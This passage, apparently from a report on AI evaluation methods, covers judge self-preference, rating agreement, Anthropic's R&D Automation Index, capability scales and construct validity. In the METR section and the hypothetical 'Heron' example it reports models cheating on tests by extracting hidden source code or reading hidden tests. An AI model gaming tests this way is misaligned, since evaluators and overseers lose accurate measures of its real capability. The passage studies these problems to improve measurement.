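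Hiding the models' names is a sensible precaution, which Ariel and Laban took when they scored chatbot answers by hand. It may not be enough when the judge is a model, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to recognise its own output. Using judges from different developers also helps. On an instruction-following test, a panel of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The judges' quality contributed more to this reduction than their variety, so adding a poor judge from another company isn't a good way to balance the panel.

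Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all the criteria together. Separating the criteria to reduce the halo effect may therefore make self-preference a little worse, which is another reason not to let a model judge its own work.

### Known answers and fresh tasks

Known-answer cases let a company test a rater directly, whatever the cause of the error. It could hide 40 repairs among the real ones, 20 it knows are sound and 20 with a fault it planted. A rater that approves 19 of the sound repairs and 6 of the faulty ones is too lenient, even though it is right in 33 of 40 cases. The company should report the two kinds of mistake separately, because they can cancel out in an average. The planted faults must also be about as subtle as real ones, since almost any rater will notice a program that doesn't run.

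This check can't detect inflation that comes from the developer's training. If a developer trains Heron on the example tasks in the rubric, or on many faults like them, Heron will repair more of the test faults. The raters may score it accurately and the rating may still be too high, because level 4 is meant to cover other faults as well. Training can have a similar effect even when no tasks are copied. Pombal and colleagues warn that a model whose own judgements guide its training may learn to satisfy its own preferences rather than get better at the task.

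Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, recommends keeping some tasks private and comparing results on them with results on the public ones. Suppose Heron repairs 88 of 100 faults that resemble the published examples, but only 71 of 100 new faults that engineers consider equally hard. The 17-point difference (95% interval about 6 to 28 points) is unlikely to be chance. One explanation is that Heron was trained towards the rubric. Another is that the engineers misjudged how hard the new faults were. To check this, the company could test an older model whose training ended before the rubric came out. If that model does equally well on both sets, Heron's gap is more likely to come from its training.

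### Comparing ratings with logs

Real work rarely comes with known answers to check ratings against, but computer systems often keep records that don't depend on a rater's opinion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. A model read each session's transcript and labelled the kind of work, and Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of whether lines of code had been added or deleted. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed such changes.

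This is good evidence that the label wasn't often applied to sessions without coding, but it doesn't show how many coding sessions the model labelled as something else. To find that out, Anthropic would have to count how many of the sessions with code changes had the right label. The records also can't confirm the model's subtler ratings, such as how much expertise the user had, because a novice and an expert may change the same number of lines.

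Under Anthropic's stricter check, a session counts as a "verified success" only if the model judges that the user achieved their goal and there is at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, saved work or explicit confirmation from the user. Among users rated as novices, 77% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 15% were verified successes. Some successes may be missing from the 15% because they left no such sign, while the 77% may include failures that looked like successes in the transcript.

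Hard evidence of success can also be biased. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, but Anthropic suggests they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code afterward, and that some sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

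A rating can be too high or too low even when everyone agrees on what the model did. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

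METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated capability depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
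| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success inflates a rating that is supposed to describe honest work, while counting it as failure can deflate the rating, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding the attempts can also bias the rating, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. When METR excluded these attempts, it lost all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

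The choice affects which model looks stronger. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is either slightly below that or far above it. The test is also weak in this range because only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

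A company with a fixed cut-off could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Heron appears to repair 82 of 100 faults, but the logs show that in 8 cases it read the hidden tests and wrote code to satisfy them. If the company counts those cases as failures, Heron scores 74%, below the 80% cut-off for level 4. If the company leaves them out, Heron scores 74 out of 92, or 80.4%, and reaches level 4. The company should choose its rule before the test and also publish the results under the alternative rules. It would be better still to hide the tests properly and rerun the 8 faults, of which Heron would need to repair 6 to reach level 4.

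## Adding ratings up over tasks and time: Anthropic's automation index

A company that has rated its models on many tasks usually wants one number for each model, but an average of ordinal ratings depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose model A gets levels 2, 2 and 5 on three tasks, and model B gets 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the levels, so the company could just as well have numbered its five levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. A would then average 4, and B would still average 3. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, B would average 4 and A only 3.3. The models performed the same in all three cases, so the average can't show which of them is better.

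Some comparisons give the same result however the company numbers the levels. For example, a model with ratings at levels 3, 3 and 5 always beats B. In general, when two models have attempted the same number of tasks, one beats the other under every numbering if it has at least as many ratings at or above each level, and more for at least one level. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because B has more ratings at level 3 or above (three against one) and A has more at level 5 (one against none).

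The company can summarise the ratings in ways that don't depend on the numbering.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile (all the ratings) | 2, 2, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | Nothing, but it is hard to read for hundreds of tasks |
| Median (the middle rating) | 2 | 3 | A's success at level 5 |
| Share at level 3 or above | 33% | 100% | How far each rating is from level 3 |
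| Share at level 5 | 33% | 0% | All differences below level 5 |

The company should choose B if it needs a model that copes reasonably well with every task, or A if it wants to hand over one task completely.

The share of ratings at or above a given level is easy to understand and track over time, but it misses changes elsewhere on the scale. A model that rose from level 1 to level 3 on every task would still have 0% of its ratings at level 4 or above. Publishing the share at or above every level solves this, but requires reporting a few more numbers.

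An item response model estimates both the ability of systems and the difficulty of tasks from the same results, and places them on one scale. It is disputed whether distances on that scale correspond to real amounts of capability.

### Does capability have a good y-axis?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, a graph of capability over time can show that models are improving but not whether progress is speeding up, because stretching or squeezing parts of the vertical axis can turn a straight line into a curve.

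The essay separates two steps in interpreting a score. The first goes from the score to what the test measured, such as skill at answering maths questions, and the second goes from that to what people care about, such as ability in mathematics. Both steps can be approximate if the score is only used to rank people. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. Saying how much better requires both steps to be nearly exact, and few people would say that the first person is 50% better.

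Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed attempt at a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with funding from Google DeepMind, sets out the method. Any one benchmark is useful only for a limited range of models, because weak models fail nearly everything on it and strong ones pass nearly everything. The ECI joins many benchmarks together with an item response model:

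score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. On a benchmark with α_b = 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. With enough overlapping results, fitting these values to all the scores together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

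The method makes no assumption about how capability changes over time or with computing power, so it doesn't build a trend into the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the scale to measure the speed of progress, estimate improvements in algorithms and look for sudden accelerations. A raw benchmark score is much less suitable for these purposes because it must level off as it nears 100%.

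The essay objects that the logistic curve supplies the distances between models. The curve makes the gap between 27% and 50% one unit and the gap between 50% and 88% two units, but other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well and would give different gaps. The ECI also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. If researchers drop that assumption, as in Mokken scaling, only the order of the models remains. If they instead choose benchmarks that all separate models equally sharply, they get a Rasch model, which has well-defined units. But those units measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and how those odds relate to ability in mathematics is as uncertain as before.

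The choice of benchmarks could also create an apparent acceleration. Researchers design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and many of those released since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of newer models. The essay finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. It suggests that this could explain some of the faster progress on the ECI since 2024, but calls its evidence "far from conclusive".

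Other scales have units that nobody had to stipulate, but they still have a problem at the second step. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, and the essay gives it as 293 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update's gain of 426 minutes would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is about 1.3 doublings. The essay argues for the logarithmic reading because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in time horizon.

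OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes another common measure, perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. These values measure prediction precisely, but OpenAI also writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values. A drop of 0.08 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in what a model can do.

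The essay argues correctly that none of these scales establishes how much more capable one model is than another. But it overstates the damage to the ECI when it calls the index's position "a counsel of despair", because many uses of the index don't need exact distances between models. The essay acknowledges that changing the curve would mostly affect small gaps and leave the broad picture unchanged. The ECI can rank models that took different tests and describe the general trend in their benchmark scores, though how well it tracks anything beyond benchmarks needs separate tests. A claim that progress has become 90% faster depends much more on the curve and the choice of benchmarks.

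### Epoch AI's automation scale

Ratings of how much work AI has taken over raise the same problem, and there is less data to fit a scale to. Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI found O\*NET's descriptions too broad for AI research and published its own list in June 2026, which divides a frontier developer's work into six categories. One category, "Run", includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large computer clusters healthy and the customer-facing service stable.

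Epoch AI then rates each task from 0 to 5:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0. Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1. Marginal | People work as before, but sometimes use AI to look things up, get ideas or polish text |
| 2. Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives most of it and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
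| 4. Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5. Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

From level 3 to level 4, AI does more of the task and people direct it less closely, but these two changes don't always happen together. An engineer might give Claude a general request, receive most of a working program and then spend a day connecting it to the rest of the system. One rater could choose level 4 because the request was general, and another could choose level 3 because the engineer still had a day's work to do.

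Epoch AI invites others to replace its subjective ratings with something better, such as internal benchmarks. It also warns that a rising average or share of automated tasks would be hard to extrapolate to full automation, because nobody knows which tasks full automation requires. For example, AI systems might never need to write a memo summarising results for colleagues. They might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of what researchers do today would miss.

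Any share of tasks also depends on how the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. That is sensible for finding out what AI can't yet do, but it affects the totals. If 3 of 10 tasks are at level 4, the share is 30%. Splitting one of those three into three smaller level 4 tasks raises the share to 5 of 12, or 42%, even though the work hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would avoid this, but AI changes those hours too. A task may take a person only ten minutes a week because Claude leads it.

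### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic applied this scale to its own work three months later. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it presented a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index drew on internal records, including Slack messages.

Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from the work of a 20% sample of its staff. It sorted these into 542 groups and then kept the list fixed so that the index would track the same tasks over time. A Claude model acting as a research agent looked for evidence of how people and AI did the work in each group, and a Claude judge used that evidence to assign a level from 0 to 5. Anthropic rated earlier months retrospectively, so the index, published in September, includes a value for February.

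The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic describes a level 5 system as one that would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without a person.

Reporting a share rather than an average level was a good choice because it doesn't require assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. The median would have been less informative, because it was 3 in August and would still have been 3 if Claude had led none of the work.

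The index uses a frozen basket of tasks, like the fixed shopping basket that statisticians use to measure inflation. If Anthropic had collected a new set of tasks every month, the index could have risen just because staff spent more time on work that Claude already led. But a frozen basket gets out of date. Staff who supervise many AI agents have tasks that hardly existed a year ago, such as deciding which agent's result to trust. Leaving out this new work makes automation across the company look higher than it is if people still lead most of the new work, and lower if Claude does.

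The groups contain about 28 tasks each on average, and giving each group a single level can exaggerate a change. Suppose the judge gives each group the level that most of its tasks have reached. If the share of tasks led by Claude rose from 40% to 60% in every group, the index would jump from 0% to 100%. Real groups differ, so the actual jump would be smaller, but the share of groups counted as led by Claude can still rise much faster than the share of tasks it leads.

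Rating old months in retrospect lets the same version of the judge rate both February and August, which avoids the abrupt changes in severity that Sunkavalli found when developers updated their models. Anthropic would have to rate the old months again each time it changed the judge. The weakness of this approach is that the records can be incomplete. AI agents leave detailed logs, while a person who solved a problem in February may have left one short message about it. Missing records could make a judge underrate or overrate what Claude did, and the error could differ between February and August. Anthropic could remove the dates to keep the judge from expecting more automation in later months, but the names of models and tools in the records would often reveal the period.

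The judge also belongs to the same family of models as the system whose role it rates, so it may show the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found in many judge models. Deciding who led a task is different from deciding whether an answer is right, so their figures may not apply here. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk and the lack of a standard method that would let other developers publish comparable figures.

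### What the agreement figures show

Anthropic compared the judge's levels with ratings by its own staff. The judge and a staff member chose the same level in 59% of cases and were within one level of each other in 97%. Two staff members chose the same level in only 35% of cases.

Chance could account for most of the 97% agreement within one level. The published shares imply that the judge put about 64% of the work at level 3, 26% at level 4 and the remaining 10% or so lower down. Suppose for illustration that all of this remainder was at level 2 and that staff used the three levels in the same proportions. If both then assigned levels at random, they would choose the same one 49% of the time (0.10² + 0.64² + 0.26²). They would differ by more than one level only when one chose 2 and the other chose 4. That would happen about 5% of the time, so they would be within one level in the other 95%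 of cases.

On these assumptions, Cohen's kappa is (0.59 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.20. The judge and staff would have achieved about a fifth of the agreement possible beyond chance.

However, the assumption about staff can't be quite right. Two people who used the levels in those proportions would agree 49% of the time even if they rated at random, but Anthropic's staff agreed in only 35% of cases. Staff probably spread their ratings more widely. If they put 20% of the work at level 2, 48% at level 3, 27% at level 4 and 5% at level 5, two of them would agree by chance about 35% of the time. The judge and a staff member would then agree by chance about 40% of the time, and kappa for that pair would be about 0.32. The true kappa depends on the full table of ratings.

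Staff may agree with the model judge more often than with each other because its ratings are close to the staff's consensus, while individual ratings are scattered around it. Some people rate more severely than others, and each may know only part of the work in a group, while the judge can read records from all of it. Suppose that the judge always chooses the consensus level and each staff member independently chooses it 59% of the time. Two staff members would then both choose it in about 35% of cases (0.59²). They would also agree when they made the same mistake, which would add about 8 points if their mistakes were split evenly between the level above and the level below. The total of about 43% is roughly consistent with the figures but slightly higher than the actual agreement among staff.

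The other possibility is that the judge agrees with people because it usually chooses the middle level. If staff put 59% of the work at level 3 and 38% at levels 2 and 4, a judge that rated everything at level 3 without reading any records would match them exactly 59% of the time and be within one level 97% of the time, the same figures that Anthropic reported. Claude put 26% of the work at level 4, so it didn't always choose the middle level, but some of its agreement with staff may still come from favoring that level.

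Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by having several people rate the same groups and comparing the judge's ratings with their average. A judge that is close to the consensus should do well even on groups staff place firmly at level 2 or 4, while one that favours the middle of the scale should do badly on them.

Agreement at level 4 matters most because the headline figure counts only that level. The first set of assumed shares has both raters putting 10%, 64% and 26% of the work at levels 2, 3 and 4. With those shares, agreement can be 59% exactly and 97% within one level only if the raters agreed on level 3 for 45% of the work and on level 2 or level 4 for another 14%. Even if all of that 14% was at level 4, staff would have confirmed only 14 of the 26 percentage points that the judge placed there, or about 54%.

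The total could still be right. In this illustration, staff also put 26% of the work at level 4, but about half of it was different work. The index would then be more reliable for measuring how much work Claude leads than for identifying which tasks it leads. Anyone using the index to decide where to add human checks would need it to identify those tasks correctly.

### How far the 26% could move

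Because the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is vague and level 3 contains 64% of the work, a small change in how the judge reads the boundary has a large effect on the index. If a more lenient judge moved 15% of the level 3 work up to level 4, the index would rise by 9.6 points, from 26% to about 36%. If a more severe judge moved 15% of the level 4 work down, the index would fall by only 3.9 points, to about 22%.

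For the same reason, mistakes don't cancel out even when they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose the judge gives a 4 to 15% of the work that truly belongs at level 3, and a 3 to 15% of the work that truly belongs at level 4. If the index then showed 26% of work at level 4, the true share would be only about 18%, with about 72% at level 3.

Chance in which tasks were selected matters less. If all 542 groups counted equally and were an independent random sample, the 95% interval around 26% would run from about 22% to 30%.

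Even so, the direction of the change since February is much more certain than its exact size. The judge put under 1% of the work at level 4 in February, so it can't have been rating much work that high by mistake at the time. A change in how it read the records could explain part of the increase, but it would have to be very large to explain all 25 points.

The shape of the rise is harder to interpret. Suppose each piece of work has an underlying degree of automation, and these degrees follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Work counts as level 4 once its degree of automation passes a fixed cut-off. Suppose also that the whole curve moves towards the cut-off at a steady speed as Claude takes on more.

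If 1% of the work is past the cut-off in February, the average is 2.33 standard deviations below the cut-off. If 26% is past it in August, the average is only 0.64 below, so the curve has moved 1.68 standard deviations in six months. Another move of the same size would put the average 1.04 standard deviations above the cut-off, with 85% of the work at level 4. A third would raise that share to 99.7%.

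| Equal steps of progress | Share at level 4 or above | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | |
| After one step | 26% | 25 points |
| After two steps | 85% | 59 points |
| After three steps | 99.7% | 15 points |

Claude's progress is the same at every step, but the index seems to speed up and then slow down. A reader who saw the share rise from 1% to 26% to 85% might think Claude was improving faster and faster, and someone who saw only the last step might think it had nearly stopped improving.

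This illustrates how a share behaves and is not a forecast for February 2027. The work could instead fall into two clusters, with a quarter of it easy to hand over and the rest much harder. The index could then stay near 26% for a long time, even while Claude kept improving. Anthropic's own monthly figures could help test the bell curve. If 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August and the curve had the same shape in February, about 34% should have been at that level or above in February. A very different figure would be evidence against both this model and the 85%.

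### What the index measures

The index covers a fixed set of tasks at one company, and a Claude model judges from the company's records how much of that work Claude leads. Like Heron's automation rating, the index could rise without a better model if the company adopted new rules, improved its tools or gave agents more computing power.

News reports sometimes made the figures sound larger or simpler than they are. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, but the 90% includes the 26%. The share at level 3 alone is about 64%. "Leads" also doesn't mean that Claude works alone. Business Today points out that Anthropic isn't claiming Claude can build its successor independently.

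The index also doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic develops its models. If Claude led 26% of the work as measured in hours, and that work no longer took any human time, the same staff could finish everything in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Time spent supervising Claude would reduce the speed-up, and time saved on level 3 work would increase it. A shortage of computing power could cancel the gain, because an experiment that has to wait for chips doesn't finish any sooner when Claude writes the code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the company's pace separately, using internal data and interviews with staff.

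## Testing whether the scale measures the capability it names

Level 4 may reflect something other than skill at repairing software, even if Heron's raters agree, correct for leniency and add up their ratings properly. For example, the fault reports may give the answers away. To find out what the level measures, the company can check whether its tasks cover the capability and whether each task works as intended. It can also check whether two measures of the same capability agree more than measures of different capabilities, and whether a model's level predicts its success on tasks it hasn't attempted.

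ADeLe, the set of rubrics that rates how much a question demands of each ability, is a well-documented attempt to run such checks on AI models. *Nature* published the paper behind it, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

### Do the tasks cover the construct?

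A question from a "reasoning" benchmark may mostly require recalling a rare fact or working through a long text. ADeLe therefore rates every question on 18 rubrics. Eleven describe general abilities: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, social cognition, three aspects of metacognition, and logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning. Five describe knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how long it would take a person), which can make a question harder without requiring more of the ability being tested. A separate measure, unguessability, records how hard it is to get the answer right by luck.

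*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe to predict unreliable answers before a model gives them. It describes a question's demands as what a fully competent solver must meet, so the demands are the same whichever model attempts the question.

The levels run from 0 to 5, and the top level is open-ended. A question is at level *l* if a group of 10ˡ people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. The group is one person at level 0, ten at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. If everyone has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. These steps have a clearer meaning than the OECD's levels, but only if raters can judge from a written description how rare a correct answer would be.

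The raters were mostly a single model. GPT-4o read more than 16,000 questions from 20 public benchmarks and assigned the levels. To check its ratings, a group of people rated a sample using the Delphi method, in which raters work towards a consensus over several rounds. The average agreement between that consensus and GPT-4o was 0.86 on an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − s²/s²ₑ

Here s² is the variance of a question's ratings, and s²ₑ is the variance if raters chose every level equally often. With six levels, s²ₑ is about 2.9.

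The r_WG of 0.86 is weaker evidence of agreement than a kappa of 0.86 would be, because r_WG is calculated against a baseline in which all levels are equally likely, and real raters don't use them equally. Suppose two raters ignore the questions and each put a random 80% of them at level 0 and the rest at level 1. Their r_WG would be about 0.95, but their kappa would be zero. This matters for ADeLe because many questions belong at level 0 on some rubrics, such as spatial reasoning and social cognition.

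The supplement to *General Scales* also reports that, in the 900 cases people rated, they never put the demand two or more levels above GPT-4o's rating. It does give examples where GPT-4o's rating was that far above theirs. For a question on the results of fertilisation, people rated the required knowledge of applied sciences at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4. The supplement presents the lack of large underestimates as a sign of quality, but large errors that all go one way also suggest that GPT-4o overstates demands. If it does, models that answer those questions will seem more able than they are.

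Two other checks are more reassuring. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed closely with its old ones (0.92). DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), so the method doesn't depend on one company's model.

Once every question is rated, researchers can compare the abilities a benchmark demands with those its makers claim it measures. The ADeLe Team did this for 14 benchmarks. Its validity percentages match the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number claimed, measured or both. SciBench, a set of science problems, has the highest figure at 40%, or two abilities out of five. Nine of the 14, including sets of questions from the SAT and LSAT admission tests, get 0%.

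ADeLe checks tests for sensitivity and specificity. A sensitive test has questions at enough different levels to tell weak models from strong ones. A specific test depends little on other abilities. A test on which every question needs reasoning can still fail if nearly all its questions are at the same level, or if they also need a lot of specialist knowledge. The LSAT result therefore doesn't mean that anyone can pass the exam without reasoning. Cambridge Judge Business School oversimplifies the finding when it says that benchmarks don't measure what they claim to measure.

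The demand levels are more informative than the percentages. MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, mostly requires reasoning at levels 2 and 3, so a high score is good evidence of moderate reasoning ability but little evidence of stronger reasoning. One version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. The easy half mostly demands level 3 reasoning, while the hard half has many more problems at level 4. Someone who saw only one of these scores might conclude that the model can reason, or that it can't, when its limit is roughly between levels 3 and 4.

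A test can also be harder without demanding much more of the capability it names. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version that requires a numerical answer and one that requires a proof. The proof version requires only slightly more reasoning but notably more comprehension, metacognition and written expression, and it uses a different marking method. The RIMO paper attributes the lower scores on proofs to a weakness in mathematical reasoning, but they could come from any of these differences.

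### Are the tasks sound?

A task can require the right ability and still be useless if its instructions or marking are faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. If the tests for about 30% of tasks reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%, and no model could legitimately reach a cut-off of 80%. If the tests accept wrong solutions, weak models pass tasks they haven't solved. If the instructions leave out something the tests require, a model that has memorised the original solution has an advantage over one that works the problem out. A very high score on such a benchmark may therefore be a reason for suspicion.

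Suppose two models solve 56% and 63% of all the tasks, and neither solves any of the 30% that are broken. If only the sound tasks are counted, the models score 80% and 90%, so both reach a cut-off of 80% that they were well below before. The company can make this correction only if it knows which tasks are broken and how, because dividing by 70% would be wrong if the models had passed some of the broken ones.

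Heron's owner could have engineers examine a random sample of its 100 faults. For each one, they would check that a correct repair passes, that a plausible but wrong repair fails, and that the report contains everything the tests check for. Examining only the faults that every model fails would overstate how many of the test's tasks are broken, because those are the most likely to be broken, and would miss the tasks that let wrong repairs through.

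ADeLe takes its questions from public benchmarks, so it inherits their errors. According to the supplement, mislabelled questions may be one reason scores on some benchmarks never reach 100%. The supplement also lists questions that both people and GPT-4o rated at level 5 and that GPT-4o answered correctly. Either both ratings were too high or something other than the rated abilities helped GPT-4o answer.

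### Do measures of the same capability agree more than others?

To support a rating for skill at repairing software, scores on two separate repair tests need to correlate clearly more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of a different skill. Suppose the company gives 20 models two repair tests and a test of summarising news articles. If the repair scores have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, but scores on the first repair test also have a correlation of 0.82 with the summarising scores, most of the agreement between the repair tests must come from something more general than repair skill.

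With AI models this is hard to achieve, because the newest and largest ones tend to be better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the problem using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 types of question, from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. Psychologists usually look for the abilities behind such scores with factor analysis, which assumes

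B = LF + E

B is the table of scores, F is each model's standing on a few hidden factors, L is how strongly each type of question depends on each factor, and E is error specific to each type of question. The method finds the factors that best explain how scores on different types of question vary together. If large models beat small ones on both sarcasm questions and shuffled-object questions, this shared variation is largely the effect of size.

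Kearns found that one factor explained 72% of the variation that the question types shared and was the strongest influence on 15 of the 19. Models with more parameters, the adjustable values set during training, tended to score higher on this factor. The number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in those scores, although the method had no information about model size. Calling the factor "general intelligence" would therefore partly be renaming model size.

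Kearns's "structured capabilities" model replaces F with capabilities that depend on the logarithm of an AI model's size, plus an error term, so two AI models of the same size can still differ. It also replaces the straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score an AI model would get by guessing. The three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links them, in that order, to simple counting and parsing, to common sense and short chains of reasoning, and to problems that require keeping track of many steps.

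Kearns credits the size term with removing the dominant factor, but the thesis's results suggest that the curve was mainly responsible. A version with the curve and no size term produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The factors in the full model also still rise with size, though this isn't necessarily a fault, because larger AI models may really be more capable.

To test whether the capabilities were useful beyond the data that produced them, Kearns left out one type of question at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weaker 80% of models to learn how the capabilities relate to the left-out scores, and predicted those scores for the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method based on principal components (a simpler way of summarising scores) and 3.561 for model size alone.

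The improvement over the earlier method is weak evidence. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and the new model did better on only 12 of the 19 types of question, a result at least that good being expected by chance about 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from one type of question, working out when someone was free. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. All the questions were multiple choice, so the results may not hold for longer tasks.

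The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it has no separate capability scores to compare. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks Epoch AI includes, and that one number can't describe uneven strengths. The team makes a related objection to factor analysis, which has found three abilities in one group of models and a single general ability in another. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect a skill that every model in a group has or that none has. Its results may therefore change with each generation of models.

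*Frontier Lag* (May 2026) compared 53 models' ECI scores with their scores on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Votes and benchmark scores have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is some evidence that the ECI reflects more than the quirks of its benchmarks.

A high correlation between two capability scales is much weaker evidence that they measure any specific capability than that they track general progress in AI. Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Chatbot Arena each have a correlation of 0.9 with general progress and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would still be 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), even if neither measured, for instance, skill at finding security flaws. A more direct check would be to take models with similar ECI scores and see whether those that do better on one security test also do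 better on another.

### Reading an ability off a curve

Researchers place a model on one of ADeLe's scales by plotting its success rate against the demand level. Most questions require several abilities, so a model may fail a question with difficult logic because the chemistry is unfamiliar. *General Scales* therefore uses only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being plotted. For example, the point for logical reasoning at level 3 comes from questions that demand level 3 logic and no more than level 3 of anything else.

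The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve through the points for levels 1 to 5. As in Irregular's method, the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses a set success rate, here 50%. A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails about half the questions at level 4.

In practice, the researchers calculate ability as the area under the curve. For a curve that starts near 100%, this area nearly equals the 50% point. For very weak models, whose curves start much lower, using the area avoids negative ability scores.

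Some points on the curves rest on few questions. For the ability to identify relevant information, 762 questions qualify at level 4 but only 23 at level 5 and 8 at level 1. The fit also assumes that every model's success rate falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. This assumption matters most for the strongest models, whose curves may not fall to 50% by level 5. The published ability charts go up to 8, and values well above 5 extrapolate beyond the questions the models attempted.

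Isolating one demand at a time also shows which scales have little evidence behind them. Success should fall as the demand level rises. It did for all of the 18 rubrics except spatial reasoning, but the relationship was weak for social cognition, everyday knowledge, and knowledge of the social sciences and humanities. The supplement attributes this to a shortage of suitable questions. Until someone adds them, a high ADeLe rating for social cognition deserves less trust than one for logical reasoning.

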